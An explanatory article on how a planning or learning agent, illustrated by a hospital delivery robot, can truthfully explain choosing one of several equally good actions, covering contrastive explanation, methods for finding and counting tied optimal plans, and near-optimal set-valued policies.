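# Explaining why an agent chose one of several equally good actions

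## Equally good actions and the question "why this one?"

Explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning are fields of artificial intelligence research on how to explain a machine's actions to people. A planning program uses a model of the world to work out what to do. A reinforcement-learning program learns by trial and error which actions work well. Both choose by an objective, which is a rule that scores outcomes. The usual explanation of a choice is that the chosen action scored higher than the alternative, but this is false when both share the top score. The program still takes one of them, and a user can ask why it took that one.

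A hospital delivery robot, for example, can take any of five routes to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward upstairs. It earns 20 points for a completed delivery and loses 1 point for each minute of travel and each unit of energy it uses.

| Route | Minutes | Energy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Lift 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ramp | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Service corridor | 7 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
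| Outdoor path | 11 | 3 | 6 |

The robot takes lift 1, and a nurse asks why. The answer "lift 1 was better than the other routes" would be false, because lift 2 and the ramp also score 10.

### The choice in the terms of planning and learning

The *state* is what the robot's model records at one moment: the robot's location, its load, its battery charge and the time. An *action*, such as taking lift 1, moves the robot from one state to another. A *plan* is a sequence of actions from the present state to the goal, such as taking lift 1 and then driving along the hall to the ward. The *cost* of a plan is the number of minutes it takes plus the units of energy it uses. Every route earns the same 20 points, so the best plan is the one with the lowest cost. Three plans share the lowest cost of 10.

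A learning agent decides step by step, often under uncertainty. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes the standard setting, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (how each action changes the state), rewards, and a discount factor γ. The return measures the agent's performance. It is the sum of the rewards still to come, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, the robot's return for a trip by lift is 20 − 8 − 2 = 10, as in the table. In many models the transition function gives probabilities instead of a single next state, because a lift may or may not be full, and the agent then maximises the expected return.

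A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The same action can therefore have different Q-values under different policies. For example, taking lift 1 has a Q-value of 10 if the policy then sends the robot straight to the ward, but 5 if it makes the robot wait five minutes upstairs first.

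The *optimal set* contains all the actions in a state, or all the plans for a problem, that attain the best value. At the pharmacy door it consists of lift 1, lift 2 and the ramp. A *tie* exists whenever this set has more than one member. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that choosing any optimal action in each state produces an optimal policy. If the robot has three best actions at the pharmacy door and two at another junction, it has six optimal policies for that pair of choices, and the objective ranks them equally. A list of the best actions in each state is therefore a compact record of every optimal policy.

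### Identical effects, equal value, near-ties

What the nurse should hear depends on which route she compares with lift 1.

If she has lift 2 in mind, the two actions have *identical effects*, meaning they lead to the same states with the same probabilities, in every respect the model represents. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formally defines two actions as equivalent at a state s if they induce the same transition probabilities, T(s, a₁) = T(s, a₂). The robot's state includes the clock and the battery, so equivalent actions also carry the same penalties. Any action equivalent to an optimal one is therefore optimal, and changing the penalties can't make one lift better than the other. If the penalty per minute were 2 points instead of 1, both lifts' values would fall to 2.

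Two actions can be equally good according to the robot's model and still differ in a way that matters to someone. For example, porters may need Lift 2 for patients' beds. If the robot's model leaves this out, the robot will treat the two lift rides as identical, even though the nurse knows of a difference she considers important. To answer her truthfully, the robot would say that its model contains no difference between the lifts. She could then point out the one that is missing.

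The ramp gets the medicine to the ward two minutes sooner than the lift but drains two more units from the battery. This is a tie of *equal value*, in which different outcomes happen to receive the same score, and it depends on how heavily time and energy are penalised. If the penalty per unit of energy rises to 1.1 points, the lift scores 9.8 and the ramp 9.6. If the penalty per minute rises to 1.1 instead, the ramp scores 9.4 and the lift 9.2. The nurse may well have a view on whether two minutes are worth two units of charge, particularly if a patient is waiting for the medicine. An answer that called the routes "the same" would hide this trade-off from her, when she could usefully object to it.

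The service corridor scores 9.8 rather than 10, so "lift 1 was better" is true according to the model. But it is almost useless to say so, because 0.2 points represents only twelve seconds of travel. Two actions are in a *near-tie* when their values differ by less than a stated margin or by less than the error of the estimate. If the figures are exact and the hospital regards anything under half a point as negligible, the robot can report a real but trivial advantage. If the robot learned its values from a few dozen trips and they could be wrong by half a point either way, it has no good evidence that lift 1 was better and should not be programmed to claim that it was.

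The usual explanation, that the alternative was not as good, works only for the outdoor path, which takes three minutes longer, uses one more unit of energy, and is 4 points worse.

### What a "rather than" question asks for

The nurse's question is *contrastive*, meaning it has the form "why A rather than B?", even if she doesn't mention B. In a user study, most of the questions people asked about plans had this form. Philosophers call A (what happened) the *fact* and B (the alternative) the *foil*.

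*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) defines valid foils for belief-desire-intention agents, programs that choose their steps from a tree of goals and sub-plans. A valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done in place of the fact, so the two must branch off from a common point in the tree where either branch would have worked. For the robot, that point is "get to the ward", and its other four routes are all valid foils. If the user names no foil, the method merges the explanations for all the valid ones, so the answer includes any factor that bears on at least one foil. For the nurse's question, the answer would include the slowness of the outdoor path, which is true but irrelevant if she was thinking of lift 2. When actions are tied, it is probably safer to find out which foil the user means, or to answer for each foil separately.

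The philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition, stated in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), requires an answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening. Lipton developed it against the philosopher David Lewis's proposal that it is enough to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lewis's example was his own trip to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash's invitation explains the choice, but his wish to be among good friends does not, because he had good friends at both places.

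In *Making a Difference*, Lipton changes the example so that both universities send an invitation. The Monash invitation still helped cause the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. Yet it no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The case of the two lifts has the same structure. The robot chose lift 1 partly because it takes only eight minutes, and lift 1's speed would not have caused a ride in lift 2. But lift 2 also takes eight minutes, so the difference condition correctly rules out lift 1's speed as an explanation of why the robot chose lift 1 rather than lift 2.

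It also rules out a second common reply as an explanation, that lift 1 gets the medicine to the ward. That reply is true, and the goal is one cause of the trip. The goal would explain why the robot went upstairs rather than staying in its dock, but not why it took lift 1 rather than lift 2 or the ramp. Like the friends in Lewis's example, it counts equally for the foil. Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation: A Structural-Model Approach* (2018) adapts these ideas to AI and includes a planning example in which the answer omits a goal that both actions achieve. His earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that people select explanations in much the same way, by looking at the difference between fact and foil.

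The ramp is a harder case for the condition. Lift 1 uses two units less energy than the ramp, and the planner took that into account, so the energy saving meets the condition if it is read literally. But the ramp is two minutes faster, which is equally valuable, and if the robot had taken the ramp, the same condition would have allowed an equally confident explanation in terms of time. Lipton acknowledges that his account leaves open what an explanation requires when several causal differences work against each other. When the options are equally good, these differences cancel out exactly, so an answer that mentions only one of them is misleading even though it is true.

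A route's position in the planner's list can meet the condition. Suppose the route planner returns the first route in its list with the highest score, and lift 1 comes before lift 2 and the ramp. Lift 1's position is then a cause of the robot's taking it, and neither of the other routes has a corresponding position. The list order is the *tie-breaker*, meaning whatever in fact selects one action from the optimal set. In another robot, the tie-breaker might be a random draw or a second criterion.

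Lipton's account of why people name a foil leads to the same result. Asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened, and that question is too vague to be useful. If the robot had not taken lift 1, the lift might have been broken, or the ward might have ordered nothing. Naming lift 2 as the foil narrows the question by holding fixed everything the two cases share, which here includes the order, the prices and the travel times. About the only thing that could then have been different is the tie-breaker.

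### Reasons and causes

The order of a list is an odd answer to "why?" because it is a cause of the choice but doesn't justify it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives a standard distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and reasons that merely explain what a person did. An earlier edition of the entry illustrates this with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing favours the killing. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the fact that he believes in it explains his act.

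The division is simpler for a robot. Here, a fact favours an action if it raises the action's score under the objective, and it is a cause if it helped bring the action about. Ordinarily, the facts that affect an action's score also cause the robot's choice. For example, the planner rejected the outdoor path because it takes eleven minutes, which lowers its score. In a tie, the fact that settles the choice favours neither action. The facts that favour lift 1 favour lift 2 equally, so the planner chose between them by their position in the list.

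The encyclopedia's account of conflicting reasons applies to the lift and the ramp. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to. If neither reason defeats the other, one may tell the joke, but it is not the case that one ought to. Similarly, under its objective the robot may take lift 1 but does not have to. Telling the nurse that no route scores higher shows her that the robot did nothing wrong, but it doesn't explain what made the robot take lift 1 rather than lift 2.

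Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. By that standard, the list order explains the ride in lift 1, although philosophers disagree about whether an arbitrary choice can be explained at all. A made-up reason does not explain the choice by any standard. If the robot reports that it chose lift 1 over the ramp "to save energy", the statement is true only if energy broke the tie. Suppose the designers had added a second criterion, that the planner takes the route that uses less energy when scores are equal. This would rule out the ramp, which uses 4 units, but the two lifts would still be tied at 2 units each, and the list order would decide between them. The ride in lift 1 would then have two true explanations. The energy saving would answer a nurse who asks about the ramp, and the list order would answer a nurse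 who asks about lift 2.

To answer such questions, a robot must therefore first detect the tie, or it will go on reporting that lift 1 was better. It must then compare the outcomes of the tied routes, because interchangeable lifts need a different explanation from routes that trade time against battery charge. That comparison cannot show how the planner chose lift 1, so the tie-breaker has to be found separately, in the code or in the records of the run. The robot can then give the nurse an answer that is true for the foil she has in mind. The designers may then change the tie-breaking so that she doesn't need to ask, for instance by making the robot always take the lift the staff expect.

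## Finding equally good plans when the model is known

Before the robot can tell the nurse that lift 2 or the ramp would have been just as good, its software has to verify that this is true. If the robot plans with an explicit model, the software can calculate this, because the model specifies the effects and cost of every action. Comparing two actions directly takes the least computation. Planning the delivery again with the nurse's alternative forced into the plan takes more, and finding or counting all the best plans takes the most.

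### Comparing two actions directly

Classical planning assumes that every action has one certain result. The model lists each action's preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and its effects (facts that it changes). To compare the lifts, the program applies both actions to the robot's present state and checks whether the resulting states match and the costs are equal. If so, any plan that works after taking lift 1 works equally well after taking lift 2. In a model with uncertain results, the program compares the transition probabilities instead.

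This check needs no search and doesn't depend on how good the planner is. Even if the planner had missed a better route, lift 2 would still be exactly as good as lift 1, although neither would be best.

The check can fail when two states differ only in which object has which name. Suppose the model also records where each lift is. A ride in lift 1 leaves lift 1 upstairs and lift 2 downstairs, and a ride in lift 2 does the reverse, so the two states don't match. Symmetry detection covers such cases, though planning researchers use it mainly to reduce search. *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024) gives the example of Gripper, a standard test problem in which a robot carries identical balls between rooms. A planner that has tried picking up one ball gains nothing by trying another.

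*Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011) describes a simple test for interchangeable objects. The program swaps the names of two objects throughout the initial state and the goal, and checks that neither the state nor the goal changes. It can reject a pair at the first mismatch. In the worst case, the running time is proportional to the number of candidate pairs times the total number of initial facts, goal facts and numeric variables. If both lifts are on the ground floor and both rides take eight minutes, swapping their names changes nothing. But if lift 2 is on the third floor, the swap changes the initial state and the pair fails. The program should therefore run the test on the state in which the robot made its choice, not just once for the building.

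More general symmetries exchange groups of things, such as lift 1 and its lobby for lift 2 and its lobby. *Policy-Space Search* (2024) defines a structural symmetry as a rearrangement of facts and actions that, among other conditions, maps goal states to goal states and non-goal states to non-goal states. A program can find these symmetries by representing the planning problem as a coloured graph and passing it to a graph solver. According to *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, computing a set of symmetries that generates all the others is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels, a problem with no known polynomial-time method. *Policy-Space Search* reduces the work by considering only exchanges between actions made from the same template, which misses symmetries between different templates. "Take lift 1" and "take lift 2" come from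 one template, so this restriction still allows lift 1 to be exchanged for lift 2.

Neither test can find the tie with the ramp, because the ramp trades charge for time and no renaming turns one result into the other. A failed test shows only that the two actions aren't interchangeable. One may be better, or they may be equally good in different ways.

### Forcing the alternative into the plan

To compare lift 1 with the ramp, the program has to compare whole plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe a method with five stages:

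1. The user asks a question, such as "why lift 1 rather than the ramp?"
2. The program turns the question into a constraint: the plan must use the ramp.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model, which produces a hypothetical model.
4. The planner solves the hypothetical model and returns a hypothetical plan.
5. The program shows this plan beside the original one and marks the differences.

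The user can then ask about either plan, and each new question adds a constraint.

The method works with an ordinary planner because it rewrites the problem. To force the ramp into the plan, it defines a new fact, "the robot has taken the ramp", makes that fact an effect of the ramp action, and adds it to the goal. To keep lift 1 out, it adds the fact "the robot has not taken lift 1" to the initial state, makes the lift 1 action delete it, and includes it in the goal.

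If the nurse asks "why lift 1?" without naming an alternative, the program can forbid lift 1 and plan again. An optimal planner again finds a plan of cost 10, which proves that lift 1 was not the only best choice. If the cost had risen, every best plan would have used lift 1. But she sees only one alternative this way, and it might be lift 2 when she had the ramp in mind.

To answer a question about replacing one action with another, the method keeps the original plan up to that action, applies the alternative, and replans from there. Krarup and colleagues warn that the result may not be optimal, because the planner chose the earlier steps to suit the original action. If the robot has already driven to the lift lobby, a plan that switches to the ramp includes the drive back, so it costs more than 10. That explains why the robot didn't turn round in the lobby, but it would mislead a nurse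 who wants to know why the robot didn't plan to use the ramp from the start. To answer her question, the program should force the ramp and forbid lift 1 across the whole plan.

A forced action may also contribute nothing to the goals. In the paper's running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets to shelves in a plan that takes 20.003 time units. To explain why Tom did not set up a certain shelf, the planner produced a plan in which Tom set it up but the shelf was never used afterwards. This plan took 23.004. If the detour had added no time, a program that compared only durations would have presented a pointless action as an equally good alternative. An extended version of the method requires the forced action to help achieve a goal. The planner met this requirement by having Tom unload a pallet on the shelf and pick it up again, in a plan that took 29.003.

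#### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues based their types of constraint on a study of real questions. They recruited 15 people through the website Prolific, none with a background in planning, and showed them three animated plans: a family crossing a river, a delivery of six packages by truck and aeroplane, and a robot placing objects on a grid. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 151 (89.9%) were contrastive and about particular decisions in a plan.

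| Question about the plan | Number |
|---|---|
| Why use action A, rather than not using it? | 75 |
| Why use A in this state, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why not use A? | 17 |
| Why perform A before (or after) B? | 10 |
| Questions about when an action happens | 14 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

For the second and third plans, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions, which must have favoured such questions. But 65 of the 67 questions about the first plan, where people could ask anything, were also "why" questions. The classification is more doubtful, because the largest group is questions about why the plan used an action at all, and the researchers supplied the foil "rather than not using it" for these. The 35 questions that set one action against another in the same state are the closest match to the nurse's question about the lifts. The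 classification doesn't separate foils that were worse from foils that were just as good, so it gives no estimate of how often people ask about ties.

#### When equal costs prove a tie

Two plans with the same cost count as a tie only if both are optimal. Proving the original plan optimal is enough, since any other plan with the same cost must then be optimal too. Without such a proof, both plans may cost more than the best one.

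Adding a constraint removes some plans from consideration and never creates a cheaper one. The possible results are therefore as follows.

| Cost of the forced plan | The original plan is known to be optimal | No one knows whether the original plan is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Impossible | The original plan was not optimal |
| Equal | The alternative ties with the original | The two plans are equally good, but a better one may exist |
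| Higher | The alternative is worse, provided the planner also solved the constrained problem optimally | Neither choice is known to be better |

A higher cost is the easiest result to misread. Suppose the planner proves that 10 is the lowest possible cost but does not solve the ramp problem optimally, and returns a plan with a needless one-minute wait. The ramp then appears to cost 11, and the robot wrongly tells the nurse that lift 1 was better. To rule the ramp out, the planner would have to show that no plan using it costs 10.

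Krarup and colleagues tested POPF, a planner for problems with durations and numbers, on 12 problems from planning competitions, using random questions to generate 840 constrained versions. On many of the harder problems, forcing the alternative led to a better plan than the original. The largest gain was on a warehouse problem, where a randomly chosen suggestion cut 84.83 from the original plan's duration of 256.171, or about a third. The constraint had removed unproductive parts of the search. None of the plans for the easier problems improved, possibly because the originals were already optimal.

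The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 versions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. These failures don't show that the alternatives are worse, let alone impossible. For each of the 12 problems, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds. That is short enough for a conversation, but it covers only the time to find a first plan, and proving a tie also requires proving that the plan is optimal.

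A second user study tested whether the comparison of plans helps people. Twenty volunteers questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or saw no use in asking more. Ten saw the costs and the differences highlighted, while the other ten saw the same two plans side by side without these aids. The median satisfaction rating on a five-point scale was 4 with the aids and 3 without. People with the aids also asked more questions, 5.1 on average against 3.7. The reported p-value of about one in ten million is far too small for 20 people and a test statistic of t = 5.57. The researchers probably treated each rating as a separate observation, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

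The study measured satisfaction but did not test whether people understood the plans. One participant wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". No such argument exists when two plans tie, though a highlighted comparison can show that their costs are equal.

### Finding or counting all the best plans

The program can keep forbidding plans. With lift 1 ruled out, an optimal planner returns lift 2 at a cost of 10, and with both lifts ruled out it returns the ramp, also at 10. With all three ruled out, it returns the service corridor at 10.2, so exactly three plans are optimal.

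Planning researchers have defined two standard problems based on this idea. *Top-k planning* means finding the k lowest-cost plans. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) defines *top-quality planning* as finding every plan whose cost is at most a bound q. For the robot, top-k planning with k = 3 returns three plans that cost 10, but doesn't show whether there is a fourth. With k = 4, it also returns the corridor, which costs more, so we know that only three plans tie. Top-quality planning with q = 10 returns all the optimal plans. Raising q to 10.5 adds the corridor, so the same procedure can also find plans within half a point of optimal.

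*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) gives a short history of the tools. Riabov, Sohrabi and Udrea introduced the first top-k planner in 2014, building on K\*, a generalisation of the shortest-path method A\*. FORBID-k rewrites the task so that plans already found no longer count as solutions, much as in the robot's example. It also derives further plans from the ones it has, to call the underlying planner less often. SymK, which the 2026 paper uses as the state of the art, explores sets of states at once instead of one at a time.

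#### Which differences count

Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, points out that the list of optimal plans can be infinite when a plan may repeat a zero-cost cycle of actions. If the robot can open and close its drawer at zero cost, it can do so any number of times on the way to the ward, and each number makes a different optimal plan. Loopless planning excludes these repetitions by allowing only plans that never return to an earlier state.

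Other variants discard plans that differ from the ones they keep only in ways the application treats as unimportant. *Unordered* top-quality planning keeps one plan from each group that uses the same actions in a different order, and *subset* top-quality planning can omit a plan if the result already contains one that uses only some of its actions. Katz and colleagues unify these variants through a relation between plans, which lets a planner omit a plan if the relation links it to one already kept. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) proposes a variant that preserves the order of some actions and ignores the order of the rest.

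This choice affects which ties a user can hear about. In one of Speck's examples, a rover's drone photographs two places, and either order costs the same. Top-k planning finds both orders, so the user can choose between them, while an unordered planner would return only one. If a hospital robot used an unordered planner, a nurse who asked why it went to ward A before ward B would be asking about a plan the software had discarded. A hospital where the order of visits matters to staff should therefore keep both plans.

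#### Proving that the list is complete

A software fault could make a planner leave a plan off its list. Katz and colleagues show how to check the list. Every listed plan must cost at most q, and a version of the task that forbids those plans must have no solution that costs q or less. The check uses existing methods for certifying that a planning result is optimal. For the robot, it would confirm that the lowest-cost plan outside the list costs 10.2. The robot could then tell the nurse that its model has exactly three best routes, which is a stronger claim than any single comparison supports.

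In theory, finding many plans can be much harder than finding one. Speck reports that deciding whether a plan of at most a given length exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Deciding whether at least k such plans exist belongs to the same class. But when the permitted length also grows only polynomially, deciding whether one plan exists is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed plan is quick to check but may be hard to find. Deciding whether k plans exist is then PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether half or more of a program's possible runs succeed. Theorists think it very unlikely that these two tasks are equally hard.

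Proving that a tie exists doesn't require counting all the equally good plans. Checking two proposed plans takes only a little longer than checking one, so when plan length is limited, the problem of deciding whether another equally good plan exists is still in NP.

#### Actions in some of the best plans

When there are millions of best plans, a complete list is of little use. In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) instead classify actions by whether they occur in some or all of the plans. A *brave* action occurs in at least one plan within the length bound, and a *cautious* action occurs in every such plan. An action that is brave but not cautious is a *facet*, and the agent can choose a plan with or without it.

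Suppose that each of the robot's plans consists of loading the medicine, taking a route and unloading it, and that loading and unloading cost nothing. The same definitions, applied to the three plans of cost 10, give this result:

| Action | Best plans that contain it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 3 of 3 | Cautious |
| Lift 1 | 1 of 3 | Facet |
| Lift 2 | 1 of 3 | Facet |
| Ramp | 1 of 3 | Facet |
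| Unload | 3 of 3 | Cautious |
| Service corridor, outdoor path | 0 of 3 | Neither |

If a nurse asks why the robot loaded the medicine, we can tell her that every best plan requires it. We can't give the same reason for taking lift 1, because two of the three best plans don't use it.

Speck and colleagues also measure how much choice an action removes. They count two facets for each facet action, one for including it in the plan and one for excluding it. An action's significance is the share of all facets that disappears when the plan must contain that action. If the ward had two equally good doors, the robot would have six best plans and five facet actions, which make ten facets. Requiring lift 1 leaves only the choice of door, which is four facets, so lift 1 has a significance of (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. Requiring a particular door leaves the choice of three routes, which is six facets, so that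 door has a significance of (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4.

Deciding whether an action is a facet is NP-complete for plans of limited length. Counting the plans exactly is #P-complete, which researchers consider much harder. The group's tool, Planalyst, counts plans by translating the task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond one-to-one to plans, then converting the formula into a form in which counting is fast. The conversion takes the most computation, but afterwards the tool can also draw plans at random with equal probability, without listing them.

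The researchers compared Planalyst with K\* and SymK on 1,094 competition tasks, allowing 30 minutes and 6 GiB of memory for each. They first limited plans to the shortest length they could obtain from public records and prize-winning planners, then raised that limit by up to half.

| Permitted length | Tasks counted by K\* | By SymK | By Planalyst | Median number of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
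| Best known | 351 | 309 | 335 | over 100 |
| 1.2 times best known | 212 | 173 | 251 | over 100,000 |
| 1.5 times best known | 112 | 91 | 170 | over 1,000,000 |

In the first row, which matters most for ties, K\* did slightly better than Planalyst. But it finished only about a third of the tasks, so a complete count is often infeasible for problems of this size. The median of over 100 plans suggests that ties are common in these benchmarks, although the count treats every reordering of the same actions as a separate plan. Planalyst does better with looser bounds, where there are too many plans to list one by one.

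Planalyst measures a plan by its number of actions, so it would give the wrong answer for the robot as modelled here. All five routes give plans of three actions, so the tool would count five equally short plans and treat the outdoor path as equal to lift 1. The designers could divide each route into equal steps worth 0.2 points, which would make the lifts and the ramp 50 steps long and the corridor 51. Or they could use a top-quality planner that takes points into account and look for facets in the plans it returns.

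Facets also let a user explore a large set of plans without reading them all. Speck and colleagues suggest that the user commit to one action at a time and see how much choice remains. For example, a hospital manager could choose lift 2 for the morning round and immediately see which other decisions are still open without increasing the plan's cost.

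## Finding equally good actions in learned values

A robot that learned its routes by trial and error may have no model to plan with, only a table or neural network of Q-values. To find out whether lift 2 was as good as lift 1, its software has to compare their estimated Q-values, which are almost never equal, even when the lifts are identical.

This happens because the robot moves the stored value of its action a small step towards the result after each trip. Suppose both lifts have a stored value of 10, the step is a tenth of the difference, and today's ride in lift 1 takes nine minutes because someone holds the door. The trip scores 9, so lift 1's value falls to 9.9 while lift 2's stays at 10. A program that looked only for equal values would report that lift 2 is better. In a neural network the values drift even more, because an update for one state also changes the values of others.

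When the learned values of two routes are exactly equal, the robot may not have tried either one. Many learning programs start every value at zero, so two untried routes both still have a value of zero. The software should check how often the robot has taken each route before it reports a tie. For routes the robot has tried, the designers need to decide how much worse one can be and still count as equally good, and then test whether the data show that the difference is within that limit.

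### Sets of nearly optimal actions

A *set-valued policy* gives a set of acceptable actions in each state instead of a single action. At the pharmacy, the robot's best routes score 10, so a margin of 5% puts the threshold at 9.5. Both lifts, the ramp and the service corridor (9.8) qualify, so the set contains every route except the outdoor path, which scores 6.

Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed an early version of this idea for systems that advise a person. A doctor might choose between two treatments with almost the same chance of success by considering side effects or expense, which the system's model leaves out. Since the system can't foresee which permitted action the person will take, the method values a set by its worst member:

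V^π(s) = min Q^π(s, a), over all actions a in π(s).

Here π(s) is the set of permitted actions in state s, and Q^π is the value of an action if the person also makes the worst permitted choice in every later state. The policy is acceptable if V^π(s) is at least (1 − ζ)V\*(s) in every state, where V\* is the best achievable value and ζ is the margin, such as 0.05.

The worst case matters because small losses add up. Suppose the ward has a second, slower door that lowers the score by 0.4 points. Taking the corridor and the usual door scores 9.8, and taking the lift and the slow door scores 9.6, so both are within 5% of the best. But taking the corridor and the slow door scores 9.4, which is below the limit of 9.5. The robot can permit the corridor, or permit the slow door after a corridor trip, but not both. There may therefore be several acceptable policies, none of which can permit another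 action without breaking the limit.

Milani Fard and Pineau looked for the policy with the most permitted actions. One of their algorithms treats the problem as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The other adds actions one at a time and abandons any branch that breaks the limit, since adding more actions can never raise the worst-case value. Both need a model of the task and can take time exponential in the number of state-action pairs.

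They tried the search on data from a depression trial with over 4,000 patients and up to four steps of treatment. The reward was 1 if the patient achieved remission and 0 otherwise. For the second step, the search gave these results across four levels of severity:

| Margin | Treatments permitted, summed over the four levels | Computing time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 5 | 3.5 |
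| 1.5% | 8 | 12.3 |
| 2% | 11 | 118.7 |

Raising the margin from 1% to 2% more than doubled the number of permitted treatments. The number of actions that count as tied therefore depends heavily on the margin someone chooses, so the robot should state its margin when it reports a near-tie.

In a separate experiment, people moved through Wikipedia pages by clicking words, trying to reach pages that contained a target word. Some saw highlighted suggestions from a set-valued policy with a 10% margin. For three of the four target words with enough data, people with suggestions found significantly more pages than people without them (for example, 2.63 against 1.94 for "marriage"). No group saw only the single best action, so the experiment doesn't show whether having several actions to choose from helped or whether any suggestions would have helped as much.

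### Learning the sets by trial and error

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a way to learn set-valued policies without a model. Their *near-greedy* rule permits every action whose worst-case value is close enough to the best achievable value:

π(s) = {a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V\*(s)}.

A simpler rule would compare each action's ordinary optimal Q-value with the threshold. That value assumes perfect choices afterwards, so the rule would permit both the corridor and the slow door, and the robot could end up with a trip worth 9.4. The near-greedy rule includes the slow door in the corridor's worst-case value, which is therefore 9.4, and the corridor is excluded. The lifts and the ramp have worst-case values of 9.6 and stay in the set.

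The learning algorithm needs an estimate of V\*, which the designers can get from an ordinary learning run. It starts every Q-value at zero and repeats these steps:

1. The agent takes an exploratory action a in state s, then observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. The program lists the actions in s′ whose current Q-values are at least (1 − ζ)V\*(s′).
3. If the list has any members, the program takes the lowest Q-value among them, multiplies it by the discount factor γ, and adds r. The result is the target.
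4. If the list is empty, the program uses the highest Q-value in s′ instead.
5. The program moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target.

Tang and colleagues prove that the near-greedy rule has exactly one solution if rewards are never negative and the agent can never return to an earlier state. The algorithm converges to that solution under the same conditions if three usual requirements are also met: the agent keeps trying every action, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the rewards have bounded variance.

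The robot's state includes the clock, so it never returns to an earlier state. But its objective subtracts penalties during the trip, and these negative rewards can leave it with no permitted route. Suppose the slow door carries a penalty of 0.9 points. Once the robot is upstairs, the penalties for the ride are in the past and the delivery is still worth 20, so a trip through the slow door is worth 19.1 and passes the 5% test. At the pharmacy, however, every lift or ramp trip has a worst-case value of 9.1, below the threshold of 9.5. The designers could avoid this by giving the whole score on arrival. After a lift ride, the slow door would then be worth 9.1 out of 10, and the rule would reject it upstairs.

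The rule may have no solution if the agent can go round in circles. In an example from the paper, an agent passes through two states to reach a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.2. From the second state it can go forward or back to the first. If the policy forbids going back, that move is worth 0.81, above the threshold of 0.8, because it delays the agent only a little. If the policy permits it, the agent could in the worst case go back forever and earn nothing, so the move falls below the threshold.

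#### Results

The near-greedy method found several routes across a frozen lake on an eight-by-eight grid and stayed within the margin. For margins below 4%, the simpler rule based on optimal Q-values exceeded the margin while permitting only slightly more actions. Tang and colleagues also tested a more cautious rule, which found no alternatives there. In a looping chain of five states, the near-greedy method matched the mixed integer program's average set size for margins up to 10%, but didn't converge at 20%.

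The clinical task used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis (a severe infection that damages the organs). The program grouped the patients' measurements into 750 health states and considered 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. With a 5% margin, half the states had more than one permitted treatment.

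No one treated patients with this policy, so the researchers estimated its value from past records, spreading 99% of the probability over the permitted treatments. Its value was 8% below that of the estimated optimal policy with one estimator and about 3% below with the other. The first loss exceeds the 5% margin, though the researchers consider the match close given the noise in the data.

In some states, the policy treated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that the treatment makes little difference. It is also possible that the data can't separate the effect of the doses from the severity of illness that led doctors to prescribe them. The near-tie isn't evidence that either choice is safe.

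Healthier patients had more permitted treatments on average, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the choice of treatment mattering less for these patients. But a percentage margin produces some of this effect by itself. A 5% margin permits a loss of 4.5 points in a state worth 90 points, but only 1 point in a state worth 20. Tang and colleagues chose a percentage because a loss that is acceptable for a stable patient might be devastating for a sick one.

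With a percentage threshold, the size of the delivery reward affects which of the robot's routes count as equally good. If a delivery earned 110 points instead of 20, the best routes would score 100 and the outdoor path 96. The outdoor path would then be within 5% of the best, even though the routes hadn't changed. A fixed margin of half a point avoids this problem and matches the 5% threshold at the present scores.

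### Testing whether the difference is small enough

A margin defines how much loss is acceptable, but the estimates must also be accurate enough to apply it. Milani Fard and Pineau note that with limited data the best action may not be statistically distinguishable from the next best. They suggest choosing sets of actions that minimise the probability of leaving out an action that is really better than one included, but they leave the algorithm for later work.

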